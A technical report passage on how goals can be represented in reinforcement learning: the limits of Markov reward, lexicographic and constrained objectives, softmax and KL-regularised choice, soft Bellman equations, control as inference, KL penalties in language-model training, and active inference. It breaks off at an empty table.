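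Pitis used seven axioms for preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Four are versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Another requires dynamic consistency, which means that an agent ranks its plans the same way before and after it takes the action that leads to them. The axioms imply a discount that depends on the state and action and can exceed 1, provided that the agent discounts in the long run. Pitis also found that an MDP with a fixed discount below 1 can match the utilities of an optimal policy exactly. Its utilities can be wrong only for policies that are not optimal.

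Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, derived the same kind of recursion from a simpler condition, memorylessness. The agent must prefer A to B exactly when it prefers t·A to t·B, where t·A is the transition t followed by A. This condition involves only the order of preferences, not their strength, but it is enough because two utility functions that rank all gambles in the same order can differ only in their zero point and unit. Therefore u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A) for some numbers r(t) and γ(t) > 0. A stronger condition makes every multiplier 1 and gives the plain sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues proved that memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth axiom, given the other four, if the discount can be any non-negative number.

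### A task that no Markov reward expresses

A preference for variety at meals violates memorylessness, because pasta at dinner is better after fish than after pasta. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* describes the same kind of problem for a designer who knows what she wants from an agent and must express it as a Markov reward. She may specify a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of histories of a given length. The paper proves that some tasks of each kind cannot be expressed by any Markov reward.

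The main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are exactly the deterministic ones that choose different actions in the two states. Suppose an agent alternates forever between lunch and dinner, and chooses fish or pasta at each. The designer accepts fish at one meal and pasta at the other, but rejects the same dish at both. A Markov reward expresses this task if both acceptable policies have a higher value at the start than both unacceptable ones.

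No Markov reward can do this. From lunch, a policy that chooses dish a at lunch and dish b at dinner has the value

V(a, b) = [ r(lunch, a) + γ r(dinner, b) ] / (1 − γ²)

because the same two rewards recur every two steps. Adding the values of the two acceptable policies counts each of the four possible rewards once, and so does adding the values of the two unacceptable policies. Therefore

V(fish, pasta) + V(pasta, fish) = V(fish, fish) + V(pasta, pasta)

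If both values on the left were higher than both values on the right, the left side would be larger. This contradicts the equation, whatever the rewards and the discount.

The task is still inexpressible if the dishes also affect which meal comes next. Suppose first that both acceptable policies are optimal in both states. Then fish and pasta both attain the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation at lunch and at dinner. The equation doesn't restrict how optimal actions are combined across states, so having fish at both meals is also optimal.

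A designer might only require acceptable policies to be better than every unacceptable one, not optimal. Even then, a reward can rank the policies this way only if the acceptable ones are connected, meaning that any one can be turned into any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. Policy improvement can reach an optimal policy through such changes without ever lowering a value, so a path that starts at an acceptable policy passes only through acceptable ones. Optimal policies are also connected to each other, because any combination of their actions is optimal. The two acceptable meal plans differ in both states, and changing only one meal gives an unacceptable plan, so no reward can rank both above every unacceptable plan. The same argument rules out a reward for "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where going left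 everywhere and going up everywhere are both acceptable but most mixtures are not.

In a second counterexample, the only acceptable policy takes an action that keeps the agent in the first state forever, and specifies a particular action for a second state, which the agent never reaches. No reward can make this policy better than one that differs only in the second state, because the agent has the same experience under both.

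The value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how often and how soon the policy visits each state. A task defined by a set of acceptable policies can therefore be written as linear inequalities in the rewards. A computer can solve these to find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. The paper's experiments applied this method to 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share of tasks that had one fell as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. The goals people care about may have more structure than these random sets.

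### Should policies define goals?

Bowling and colleagues object to defining a goal as a set of policies. If the goal already specifies what to do in every state, an agent can achieve it by following the instructions, which takes little intelligence. They want the goal to be defined before the environment, so that the agent has to find a good policy itself. Their account also rules out preferring one policy over another when the two differ only in a state the agent can't reach. Both policies produce the same histories, so an agent whose preferences are about histories must be indifferent between them.

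Goals also combine in ways that policies do not. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that wants a big cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the big cheese and a small pink one in another. Averaging the two routes may take the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. If the rat combines the goals before planning, it finds a route to all three. A policy is the result of planning for one goal in one environment, and it does not contain the information needed to plan for another.

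The first counterexample, however, still holds when histories are ranked instead of policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* shows that no Markov reward can express a ranking that places the two mixed histories above the two uniform ones. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom. Pasta is the better dinner after fish at lunch, so the axiom requires a pasta dinner to have higher utility on its own than a fish dinner, but fish is the better dinner after pasta at lunch, so the axiom also requires the opposite.

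This explains why the task has no Markov reward, but wanting variety is still coherent. The temporal axiom is better understood as a condition on preferences and the state description together, because a Markov reward would be possible if the state at dinner included what the agent had for lunch. Researchers supply such memory with reward machines, which *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) illustrates with tasks that an agent must complete in a fixed order.

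### Incomparable goods

The other axioms can also fail for goals that seem reasonable. Completeness fails if an agent cannot rank two options, which is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose a student cannot choose between law and music. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in law would lead her to choose law. If she is still undecided despite the extra money, the two careers are incomparable for her. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses virtues such as justice and mercy in terms of incomparability, and the economist Robert Aumann, who developed a utility theory without completeness.

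A single reward function cannot represent an agent that is undecided between two careers and stays undecided when one of them comes with a small bonus. The function gives each career a number, so if the numbers are equal, any bonus breaks the tie. One could instead use several reward functions and say that the agent prefers one policy to another only when all of them rank it higher. Each function would have its own Bellman equation for a fixed policy, but the best action would no longer be well defined, because several actions might remain with none better than the others. A designer who uses only one reward function has to add rankings that the agent's preferences do not contain.

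### Strict priorities

Continuity fails when one aim has absolute priority over another. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study an agent that regards one outcome, a disaster, as infinitely bad, so it prefers any safe outcome to a gamble with even the smallest chance of disaster. If the agent prefers a large reward to a small one, continuity requires some mixture of the large reward and disaster to be exactly as good as the small reward. No such mixture exists, because the agent prefers the small reward whenever the mixture includes any chance of disaster, and otherwise prefers the large reward.

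The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that preferences which satisfy the other three axioms still have a utility, in the form of a list of numbers. The agent compares the first numbers and looks at the second only if the first are equal, as in alphabetical order. Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness and derive

u(t·h) = r(t) + Γ(t) u(h)

where u and r are now lists and Γ(t) is a matrix. Each number in the matrix's output can depend on numbers of equal or higher priority but not on those of lower priority. In the disaster example, the first number is the probability of safety minus 1, and the second is the expected reward from histories that remain safe. A Bellman-type recursion therefore does not require continuity.

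Optimal policies also keep most of their usual properties. A finite problem has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, and the agent can find it by choosing the best action in each state according to the ordered list. The proof assumes that every number in the list is discounted, as with γ below 1. The probability of safety is not discounted, so the disaster example needs a separate argument.

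In a known environment, an ordinary reward can often imitate a strict priority. Suppose that whenever two policies have different risks of disaster, those risks differ by at least 0.001, and that expected returns before any penalty for disaster differ by at most 100. A penalty above 100,000 then makes the safest policies best, and the other rewards determine the ranking among equally safe policies. The same penalty may be too low in an environment where the differences in risk are smaller. No finite penalty works in every environment, so the difference between a large penalty and a strict priority matters most if a goal is supposed to be independent of the environment.

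Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals that allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice. An agent that puts safety first in this sense would give up any amount of reward for a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk, whereas most people who say that safety comes first still accept the small risk of driving to the cinema.

### Constraints and several rewards

A more common way to handle safety is to set a limit, as in a constrained MDP, where the agent maximises one expected total while keeping another above a threshold. Such goals can violate independence, which disrupts the recursion more than violating continuity does. In a delivery-robot version of an example from Bowling and colleagues, a fast day earns 1 and uses one unit of energy, a rest day earns 0 and gains one unit, and the robot's expected energy balance must not be negative.

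| Gamble | Expected earnings | Expected energy | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: even chance of fast or rest | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B: fast for certain | 1 | −1 | No |
| Even chance of A or rest | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Even chance of B or rest | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The robot prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. When each is mixed with an even chance of rest, the robot prefers the mixture containing B, which now respects the limit and earns more. This reversal violates independence. The robot's preference for or against a fast day depends on whether it might have rested instead, even after chance has ruled out rest. The value of what follows therefore depends on more than the present state, which is why an optimal policy for a constrained MDP may depend on where the agent starts and may have to choose actions at random.

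Several rewards together can specify tasks that a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a suitable set of Markov rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Suppose an agent chooses fish or pasta for each of a day's two meals, and the designer wants it to have one of each. One reward could count fish dishes and another pasta dishes, with an expected total of at least 1 required for each. The only deterministic policies that qualify are fish then pasta and pasta then fish. But an agent that tosses a coin before each meal also qualifies, because the requirements apply to expected totals, even though it has the same dish twice half the time.

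Abel and Ho list other ways to write down goals, including average reward, temporal logic and programs that generate rewards, and classify most of them as more expressive than Markov reward. They report that dynamic programming can still be used for average-reward and constrained goals, so greater expressivity doesn't always rule it out. They leave open which axioms a general theory of goals should adopt.

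Skalse and Abate discuss modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as exploring while always remaining able to return to the starting point. Two agents might make the same journey without turning back, but with a collapsed bridge behind one of them. Only the other agent, which could still return, satisfies the goal. If their observations do not reveal the state of the bridge, their histories are identical, and so is any reward computed from those histories. A designer who knew the transition probabilities could penalise every state from which return is impossible, but would have to work out a new reward whenever the roads changed.

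## Softmax choice as a trade of reward against information

So far, this report has used the softmax policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), to model agents that fall short of the optimum. A third view of goals holds that this policy is optimal for an agent that starts with some tendency to act and loses reward for departing from it.

Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, justified such a penalty by arguing that a real agent cannot search without limit for the best action, so it has to weigh the utility of a better action against the resources needed to find it. They took the form of the penalty from thermodynamics, because anything that processes information is a physical system. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) describes their later theory, in which the penalty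 is the KL divergence of the agent's final distribution over options from its prior one.

### Why a random policy can be optimal

Let π0 be a reference policy, which gives the probability of each action before the agent deliberates. It might be a coin toss or a habit. In a single state with known action values Q(a), the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − (1/β) Σₐ π(a) log[ π(a) / π0(a) ]

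The last sum is KL(π‖π0), the KL divergence of π from π0. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The objective subtracts 1/β units of reward for each nat of divergence.

In state A of the two-state example, the optimal action value of going is 0.86 higher than that of the alternative. With a coin toss as the reference policy π0 and β = 1, raising the probability of going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.086 to the expected value and only 0.02 to the penalty for departing from π0. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds the same 0.086 to the expected value but 0.33 to the penalty. The best probability therefore lies between 0.5 and 1. The agent never gives zero probability to an action that π0 allows, because the last step towards certainty always adds more to the penalty than to the expected value.

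To find the exact optimum, define a new policy by reweighting the reference:

π\*(a) = π0(a) exp(βQ(a)) / Z, where Z = Σₐ π0(a) exp(βQ(a))

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(a) = (1/β) [ log Z + log π\*(a) − log π0(a) ]. When this replaces Q(a) in the agent's objective, the terms in π0 cancel, leaving

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π‖π\*)

The agent can't change Z, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the only optimal policy, and (1/β) log Z is the most the agent can achieve. If π0 is uniform, it cancels from π\* and the rule becomes the ordinary softmax, which gives going a probability of 0.70.

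The choice of reference policy π0 matters a good deal when β is small. An agent whose habit is to go one time in ten will go with probability 0.21 at β = 1 and 0.89 at β = 5. The policy approaches π0 as β approaches 0. As β grows without limit, the agent chooses the best action that π0 allows, dividing its choices among equally good actions in proportion to their probabilities under π0. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, use the same formula with π0 as the agent's habits and a cost in place of −Q. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* writes λ for 1/β and calls the reference a default policy.

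This agent strictly prefers a gamble between going and staying to either action for certain. Expected utility theory rules this out, because a gamble's expected utility is never higher than that of its best outcome. If the information cost is part of the agent's goal, its preferences over gambles violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Another reading keeps the goal as ordinary reward and treats the cost as a fact about how the agent pursues it. The mathematics fits this reading if the agent selects a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action. *A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropy-regularised Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2023) does this in its proofs, treating the KL divergence as an extra cost of the selected distribution. The problem is then an ordinary MDP with a larger set of actions.

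KL divergence is less clearly a measure of the effort of deciding. An agent could calculate for an hour and conclude that its habit was right, and the divergence would be zero. The formula also takes the action values as given, although computing them is usually the hard part. The divergence measures how far deliberation moved the agent's choices, so it matches the effort only if larger changes take proportionally more work.

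### The soft Bellman equation

In a longer problem the agent pays for its departure from π0 at every step, so the value of a state has to include future information costs as well as future rewards. Given the action values in a state, the best achievable total is still (1/β) log Z. This replaces the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ π0(a | s) exp( βQ(s, a) )

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

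V is now a soft value, a logarithm of averaged exponentials that lies between the average of the action values under π0 and their maximum. As β approaches 0, V approaches the average, and the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation for π0. V approaches the maximum as β grows. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) places both equations in one family, connected by the parameter β. It also applies the same kind of average to chance events, which makes the agent sensitive to risk.

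Value iteration still works for soft values. Adding D to every action value multiplies each exponential by exp(βD), which raises the soft value by exactly D. Adding less than D to some of them raises it by at most D. Two sets of action-value estimates that differ by at most D therefore give soft values that differ by at most D. The contraction argument for the ordinary optimality equation then applies to the soft equation, which also has exactly one solution. *A Convergence Result for Regularized Actor-Critic Methods* (2019) reports that the contraction holds for a wide class of penalties on the policy, including the standard one, entropy. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) argues that value iteration also converges in undiscounted problems with a penalty for departing from a baseline policy.

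The gap between the soft value and the ordinary optimum depends on β. With a uniform reference over n actions, a deterministic policy diverges from the reference by log n nats per step. The agent could always follow the ordinary optimal policy and accept the resulting penalty, so its soft value is at most log n / (β(1 − γ)) below V\*. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies how closely such problems approximate the ordinary one. The loss of actual reward can be much smaller than the bound. In the two-state example, a soft agent with a uniform reference that starts from A collects 17.67 at β = 1 and 18.59 at β = 5. The optimum is 18.62.

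### β as the price of a constraint

An agent might have a fixed information capacity K instead of a penalty for each nat it uses. It would then maximise expected value subject to KL(π‖π0) ≤ K. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* presents Ortega and Braun's theory in these terms.

The policy that goes from A with probability 0.70 is 0.085 nats from a coin toss, and it is the best policy for an agent with a budget of 0.085 nats. Any policy within that budget that had a higher expected value would also be better for the agent that loses 1 unit of reward per nat, but the 0.70 policy is already the best for that agent. A small increase in the budget raises the best expected value by 1/β times the increase. Economists call this rate a shadow price. Once the budget reaches 0.69 nats, the agent can go every time and more information would not improve the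 result, so the shadow price is zero and β is infinite.

The two agents respond differently if all the action values double. An agent that trades reward against information at a fixed rate now goes with probability 0.85, because choosing accurately gains more reward. An agent with a fixed limit on information still goes with probability 0.70, and its β falls from 1 to 0.5. Treating β as a constant trait of an agent therefore assumes that the agent can use more information to choose more accurately when more is at stake.

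### Luce's axiom and noisy utilities

Softmax choice has older derivations that do not involve information. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed an axiom under which someone who chooses tea twice as often as coffee when only these are on offer keeps the same ratio when juice is added. Let v(a) be the odds of choosing a over some fixed standard option. The axiom then implies that the probability of choosing a from a menu is v(a) divided by the sum of v over the menu.

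Luce's choice rule becomes softmax if we write v(a) = exp(βQ(a)). Any positive v can be written this way, so this step has no empirical content unless Q is determined independently, for example from measured rewards. In Luce's theory alone, β only sets the unit for the logarithm of v.

Luce's axiom fails when options are near-copies of each other. Suppose a traveller takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The axiom keeps the car and the red bus equally likely, so if the two buses are also equally likely, each option has a probability of one third. But someone who doesn't care about the colour of a bus would presumably still drive half the time. In the information account, an agent that values all three options equally does so if its reference policy gives the car a weight of one half and each bus one quarter.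 A uniform reference policy gives the implausible one third, because its weights depend on how the options are divided into actions.

Economists usually derive the softmax rule from random utility. The agent adds a random term ε(a) to each action value and takes the action with the highest sum. The derivation assumes that these terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that ε is below x is exp(−exp(−βx)). Daniel McFadden based a widely used analysis of choices, such as how to travel to work, on this assumption.

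The result follows from a change of variable. If ε has this distribution, exp(−βε) has the same distribution as the waiting time for a random event that happens on average once per unit of time. Choosing the action with the largest Q(a) + ε(a) is the same as choosing the one with the smallest exp(−βε(a)) exp(−βQ(a)), which is distributed like the waiting time for an event with rate exp(βQ(a)). The probability that a given action has the shortest waiting time is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax rule. Here β sets the size of the noise, whose standard deviation is about 1.28/β in units of reward.

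John Rust extended this model to decisions over time in 1987, in a study of when the head of maintenance at a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, replaced engines. Each month brings new random terms, which the decision-maker knows and the researcher does not. They are real advantages and disadvantages of acting that month, such as a free mechanic. The manager always takes the best action, and his choices look random only to the researcher. Because he will also be able to respond to next month's circumstances, his value function contains the expected maximum of the noisy action values. For Gumbel noise with an average of zero, this is

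(1/β) log Σₐ exp( βQ(s, a) )

The formula is the soft value without the reference policy. It equals the expected action value plus 1/β times the entropy of the choice probabilities. Entropy, −Σₐ π(a) log π(a), measures randomness and ranges from 0 when one action is certain to log n when all n actions are equally likely. In Rust's model, the entropy term is the average random advantage of the selected action, so it is part of the manager's payoff. Reinforcement learning researchers use the same recursion for agents that receive a bonus for entropy itself.

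### Four versions of softmax in the two-state example

In a single decision, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty relative to a uniform policy lead to the same choice, because the KL divergence from a uniform policy is log n minus the entropy, and so the two objectives differ by a constant. Over many steps, this constant can affect the choice. For the two-state example at β = 1, the table shows the probability of going from A and the reward that the resulting policy actually collects from there.

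| How the agent computes its values | V(A) | V(B) | Q(A, go) − Q(A, stay) | Probability of going | Expected return from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimal values | 18.62 | 20.69 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 17.43 |
| Expected rewards, allowing for its own softmax choices | 17.59 | 19.85 | 1.03 | 0.74 | 17.59 |
| With an entropy bonus | 20.30 | 22.06 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 17.12 |
| With a KL cost from a uniform reference | 17.07 | 19.42 | 1.12 | 0.75 | 17.67 |

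One can check the last two rows by hand. In both rows, V(B) = 3 + 0.45 V(A) + 0.45 V(B), because the agent has only one action at B. With the entropy bonus, V(A) = log[ exp(1 + 0.9 V(A)) + exp(0.9 V(B)) ]. The action values are 1 + 0.9 × 20.30 = 19.27 for staying and 0.9 × 22.06 = 19.85 for going, and the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials is 20.30, which matches V(A). The KL version puts a factor of ½ before each exponential. Its action values are 16.36 and 17.48, which give V(A) = 17.07.

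The agent that uses ordinary optimal values ignores its own future lapses and overrates A by more than a point. An agent that allows for these lapses gives A a lower value. Staying always leads back to A, while going leads to B first, so this lower value widens the gap between the two actions and the agent goes more often.

The entropy bonus and the KL penalty lead to different policies because B has only one action. The entropy at B is therefore zero, while at A the agent can receive a bonus of up to 0.69 for choosing randomly. Staying at A lets it receive another bonus on the next step, so staying becomes more attractive and the probability of going falls to 0.64. Under the KL penalty, the agent loses nothing at B, where the only available policy is the reference policy, but it loses something on every visit to A unless it chooses both actions with equal probability. This makes B more attractive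 and raises the probability of going to 0.75. The two objectives differ by log 2 on each visit to A and are equal at B. If every state had the same number of actions, the difference would add the same constant to all values and the policies would be identical.

As a result, the behavior of an agent with an entropy bonus depends on how the modeler lists its actions. Suppose B had two buttons that did exactly the same thing. The agent could then earn 0.69 in B by pressing them at random, and its probability of going from A would rise from 0.64 to 0.75. A low β also does not make this agent choose evenly in each state. As β approaches 0, the KL agent with a uniform reference goes from A with probability 0.5, but the entropy agent does so with probability of about 0.34, because it values only having more choices to make at random.

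### When Boltzmann averaging breaks the contraction

The second row of the table uses a Boltzmann average, which weights each action value by its softmax probability and adds no bonus or penalty. Many learning methods use this rule because it gives a softmax agent's expected reward. But the values and the policy determine each other, and the resulting equations can have more than one solution.

The Boltzmann average can change by more than the action values do. At β = 1, the average of 0 and 2 is 1.76, and the average of 0 and 3 is 2.86. Raising one value by 1 raises the average by 1.10 because the better action gains probability as well as value. Multiplying this increase by a discount factor of 0.98 still leaves it above 1, so the contraction argument no longer applies. The soft value with a uniform reference rises by only 0.92 in the same case.

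Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an MDP with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.98 in which the Boltzmann equation has two solutions for a range of β. An agent can therefore hold either of two sets of values, each consistent with the behaviour it produces. They ran SARSA, a learning method that adjusts the value of an action towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next action taken. At β = 16.55 the estimates never settled, because random errors in learning kept moving them between the two solutions.

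The proposed remedy, mellowmax, is the logarithm of averaged exponentials, which is the soft value with a uniform reference. With mellowmax, the same MDP has a single solution, and the updates converge to it quickly. The most random policy whose expected action value equals mellowmax is again a softmax, but its β varies from state to state. It is therefore hard to combine a fixed β across states with guaranteed convergence unless the agent's values include an entropy bonus or an information cost.

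The failure does not occur in every problem. At β = 1, the two-state example has only one solution under Boltzmann averaging. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) found that deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate action values, had better test scores when a Boltzmann average replaced the maximum in their learning targets. The improvement did not depend on how the agent explored. The soft value still has a theoretical advantage because it solves a maximisation problem, whereas a Boltzmann average only describes the consequences of a rule for choosing.

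### KL control

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) penalizes the agent for directly changing the probabilities of the next state, instead of the probabilities of its actions. This greatly simplifies the Bellman equation. Let p0(s′ | s) be the passive dynamics, which describe how the state changes if the agent does nothing. The agent can replace them with any distribution u(s′ | s) that gives no probability to transitions that are impossible under p0. Its total cost in state s is q(s) + KL(u‖p0), where q(s) is the cost of being in that state.

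In one of Todorov's examples, an agent can bias a coin that has a cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Leaving the coin fair has an expected cost of 0.50. Making it always land tails has an information cost of 0.69. The best choice is to reduce the probability of heads to 0.27, for a total cost of 0.38.

For a task that ends in a goal state, let v(s) be the lowest expected total cost from s. The earlier derivation of softmax applies again, with next states in place of actions, −v in place of Q, and β = 1. If z(s) = exp(−v(s)), which Todorov calls the desirability of s, the best u(s′ | s) is proportional to p0(s′ | s) z(s′), and

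z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σₛ′ p0(s′ | s) z(s′)

This equation is linear, so the agent can find the optimum by solving one set of linear equations, without searching over actions or alternating between evaluating and improving a policy. The soft Bellman equation for actions does not generally become linear in this way, because the average over chance events is inside the exponential. Discounting also makes the equation nonlinear, because z(s′) is then raised to the power γ.

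Ordinary problems can be approximated in this form. Todorov computed shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers about five times faster than with dynamic programming, and rounding his results down gave the exact lengths. He also converted a machine-repair problem with 100 states and 50 steps. The resulting policy was 0.9% worse than the optimal one, compared with 64% worse for a random policy. However, this form requires the control cost of changing transition probabilities to equal the KL divergence, and the real control cost in a given machine or muscle may be quite different.

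*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gomez and Opper, 2009) applies the divergence to whole trajectories instead of single steps. Under the best distribution, each trajectory's probability is proportional to its probability under the passive dynamics times exp(−total state cost). One can then find the optimal control by calculating or approximating this distribution with the methods statisticians use to infer hidden causes from data.

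One test of the idea uses a toy problem with eight blocks, arranged in two stacks of four on opposite sides of a ring with four positions. Each step can move one block to a neighbouring position, and the state cost is lowest when all the blocks form one stack. When this cost has a weight of 10, the best first move takes a block from either stack in either direction, each with equal probability, and choosing one of these moves with certainty is worse. When the weight is 2, the most probable first move is to leave the blocks where they are, because building the stack is no longer worth the control cost. A planner with the goal "make one stack" would build it in both cases. The weight plays the same role as β.

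### Control as inference

These results suggest that an agent could choose its actions by inference alone, by inferring which actions it probably took given that it did well. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) sets out this approach. It adds an imaginary event, "success", at each step, which happens with probability exp(r(s, a)). For these to be valid probabilities, no reward can be positive, but one can always ensure this by subtracting the largest reward from all of them. The probability of succeeding at all steps is then the exponential of the total reward. If the reward is multiplied by a factor β, a larger β makes success depend more strongly on the reward.

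By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory given success is proportional to its original probability times exp(total reward). In a deterministic environment where all actions are equally likely beforehand, this gives exactly the policy that maximises reward plus entropy. When outcomes depend on chance, conditioning on success can favour an action with lower expected reward. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of −3, while a risky one gives 0 with probability 0.1 and −10 with probability 0.9. The risky action has an expected reward of −9, but its probability of success is 0.1 + 0.9 exp(−10), or about 0.10, while that of the safe action is exp(−3), or about 0.05. If both actions were equally likely beforehand, an agent that succeeded took the risky one with probability 0.67.

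This answer is correct, but the question is the wrong one for an agent that has yet to act. Most people who became rich overnight bought a lottery ticket, which is no reason to buy one. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of chance events as well as actions. Given that the agent took the risk and succeeded, the good outcome has a probability above 0.999, although it really happens one time in ten. In general, naive conditioning gives the recursion

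Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′))

in which one very good outcome can outweigh several likely bad ones. Todorov's equation for desirability has the same form. There it is appropriate, because his agent really can shift the probabilities of the next state and pays for doing so. An agent that can't influence a coin makes a mistake if it calculates as though it could.

Levine's repair is to hold the transition probabilities at their true values and let only the policy vary. Among all the distributions over trajectories that the agent can actually produce, it looks for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution given success. The terms for chance events then cancel, leaving the objective

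E[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ]

The objective is expected reward plus entropy, and solving it backwards from the last step gives the soft Bellman equation with an ordinary average over next states. The probability of taking the risky action falls to 0.0025. The method still counts as inference, because statisticians call this kind of restricted approximation variational inference. But the restriction comes from what the agent can control, not from conditioning on success.

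Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, show how each assumption shapes the objective. Holding the dynamics fixed removes the divergence term for states, and a uniform prior over actions turns the divergence term for actions into an entropy bonus. A different prior would give a KL penalty with that prior as the reference policy, though Levine points out that one can also absorb such a prior into the reward. Millidge and colleagues also note that the entropy bonus leads only to random exploration. Active inference directs the agent towards what it needs to find out, and it puts goals into the agent's beliefs instead of conditioning on success.

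This is not a defect for an agent that already knows its environment, but it matters when the agent still has to learn the rewards or the transition probabilities. An entropy bonus rewards an agent for pressing two buttons equally often even after it has learned exactly what both do. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) argues that Levine's framing has a simple shortcoming as an account of learning to control an unknown system, and presents K-learning as a principled modification.

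### Training language models

Developers of language models use a KL penalty when they train a model to produce text that people rate highly. The reference policy is the model before this stage of training. The reward usually comes from another model that predicts people's ratings. The penalty discourages the trained model from moving far from the reference, where its text might exploit errors in these predictions. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses learning with an objective of this kind and defines its value function recursively. Sweeney and colleagues mention a related case, the program Cicero, which used a KL penalty on its policy to play the negotiation game Diplomacy.

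In this field, β usually multiplies the KL divergence, so it is a temperature and corresponds to 1/β in the notation used here. A larger β then keeps the model closer to the reference, rather than making it follow the reward more strictly. Suppose the reference model gives reply A 90% of the time and reply B 10% of the time, and B's reward is higher by 1. If β = 0.5 is a temperature, training to the optimum raises the probability of B to 45%. Someone who mistook β for an inverse temperature would predict 15%.

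## Goals as prior beliefs in active inference

Control as inference starts with an agent's rewards and infers which actions the agent probably took, given that it succeeded. Active inference replaces the rewards with a prior belief that the agent will occupy certain states, and the agent acts to make this belief come true. For example, someone who expects a body temperature of about 37 °C puts on a coat when the temperature drops.

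The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed active inference. *What is value* replaces the policies and cost functions of optimal control with prior beliefs about how one state will follow another. The agent expects its states to change as they would under a good policy, and its actions fulfil that expectation. Friston and colleagues argue that prior beliefs can express any optimal policy, and they want to fit optimal control into a theory that also covers perception. *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) adds that active inference has no value function, because free energy is the only quantity the agent optimises.

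### Free energy and surprise

The surprise of an observation o is −log P(o), where P(o) is the probability the agent's generative model assigns to it. If an agent expects to feel warm with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1, feeling warm has a surprise of 0.11 and feeling cold has a surprise of 2.30. An agent that keeps its average surprise low stays in the states it expects to be in. For a living thing, these are roughly the states in which it can survive.

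Surprise is often hard to calculate, because the agent would have to consider every hidden state that could have caused the observation. Variational free energy is a substitute that avoids this calculation. If q(s) is the agent's belief about the hidden state s, its free energy is

F = E[ log q(s) − log P(o, s) ] = −log P(o) + KL( q(s) ‖ P(s | o) )

where the average is over q. The KL divergence is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. Perception reduces the divergence by moving q towards the correct belief given the observation. It can't reduce the surprise itself, because the agent has already made the observation. Action can, because it changes what the agent observes next. A person who feels cold may correctly infer that a window is open, but has to close it to feel warm again.

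In active inference, the agent forms beliefs about what it will do instead of selecting actions directly, and its body carries out actions drawn from these beliefs. The agent plans by inferring its own future behaviour, and its goal is part of the prior for that inference.

### Preferences as log probabilities

The 2013 paper specifies the goal as a probability distribution C(s) over the states the agent might end up in. The utility of a state is log C(s). In the paper's example, an agent has 16 rounds in which to accept an offer. It starts with a low offer, which may disappear or be replaced by a high one. The agent believes it will end up having accepted the high offer with probability 0.78 and the low offer with probability 0.11. Three states in which it has accepted nothing share the remaining probability equally. The utilities are therefore −0.25 for the high offer, −2.25 for the low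 offer and −3.25 for each of the other three states.

To score an action sequence, the agent compares the final states that the sequence would probably bring about with the final states it prefers. Let P(s | k) be the probability of ending in state s after the k-th sequence. Its score is

Qₖ = −KL( P(s | k) ‖ C(s) ) = Σₛ P(s | k) log C(s) − Σₛ P(s | k) log P(s | k)

The first sum is the expected utility. The second, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the final state, so the agent favours sequences with high expected utility and an uncertain final state. The table gives the scores of four prospects in the offer game.

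| Prospect | Expected utility | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
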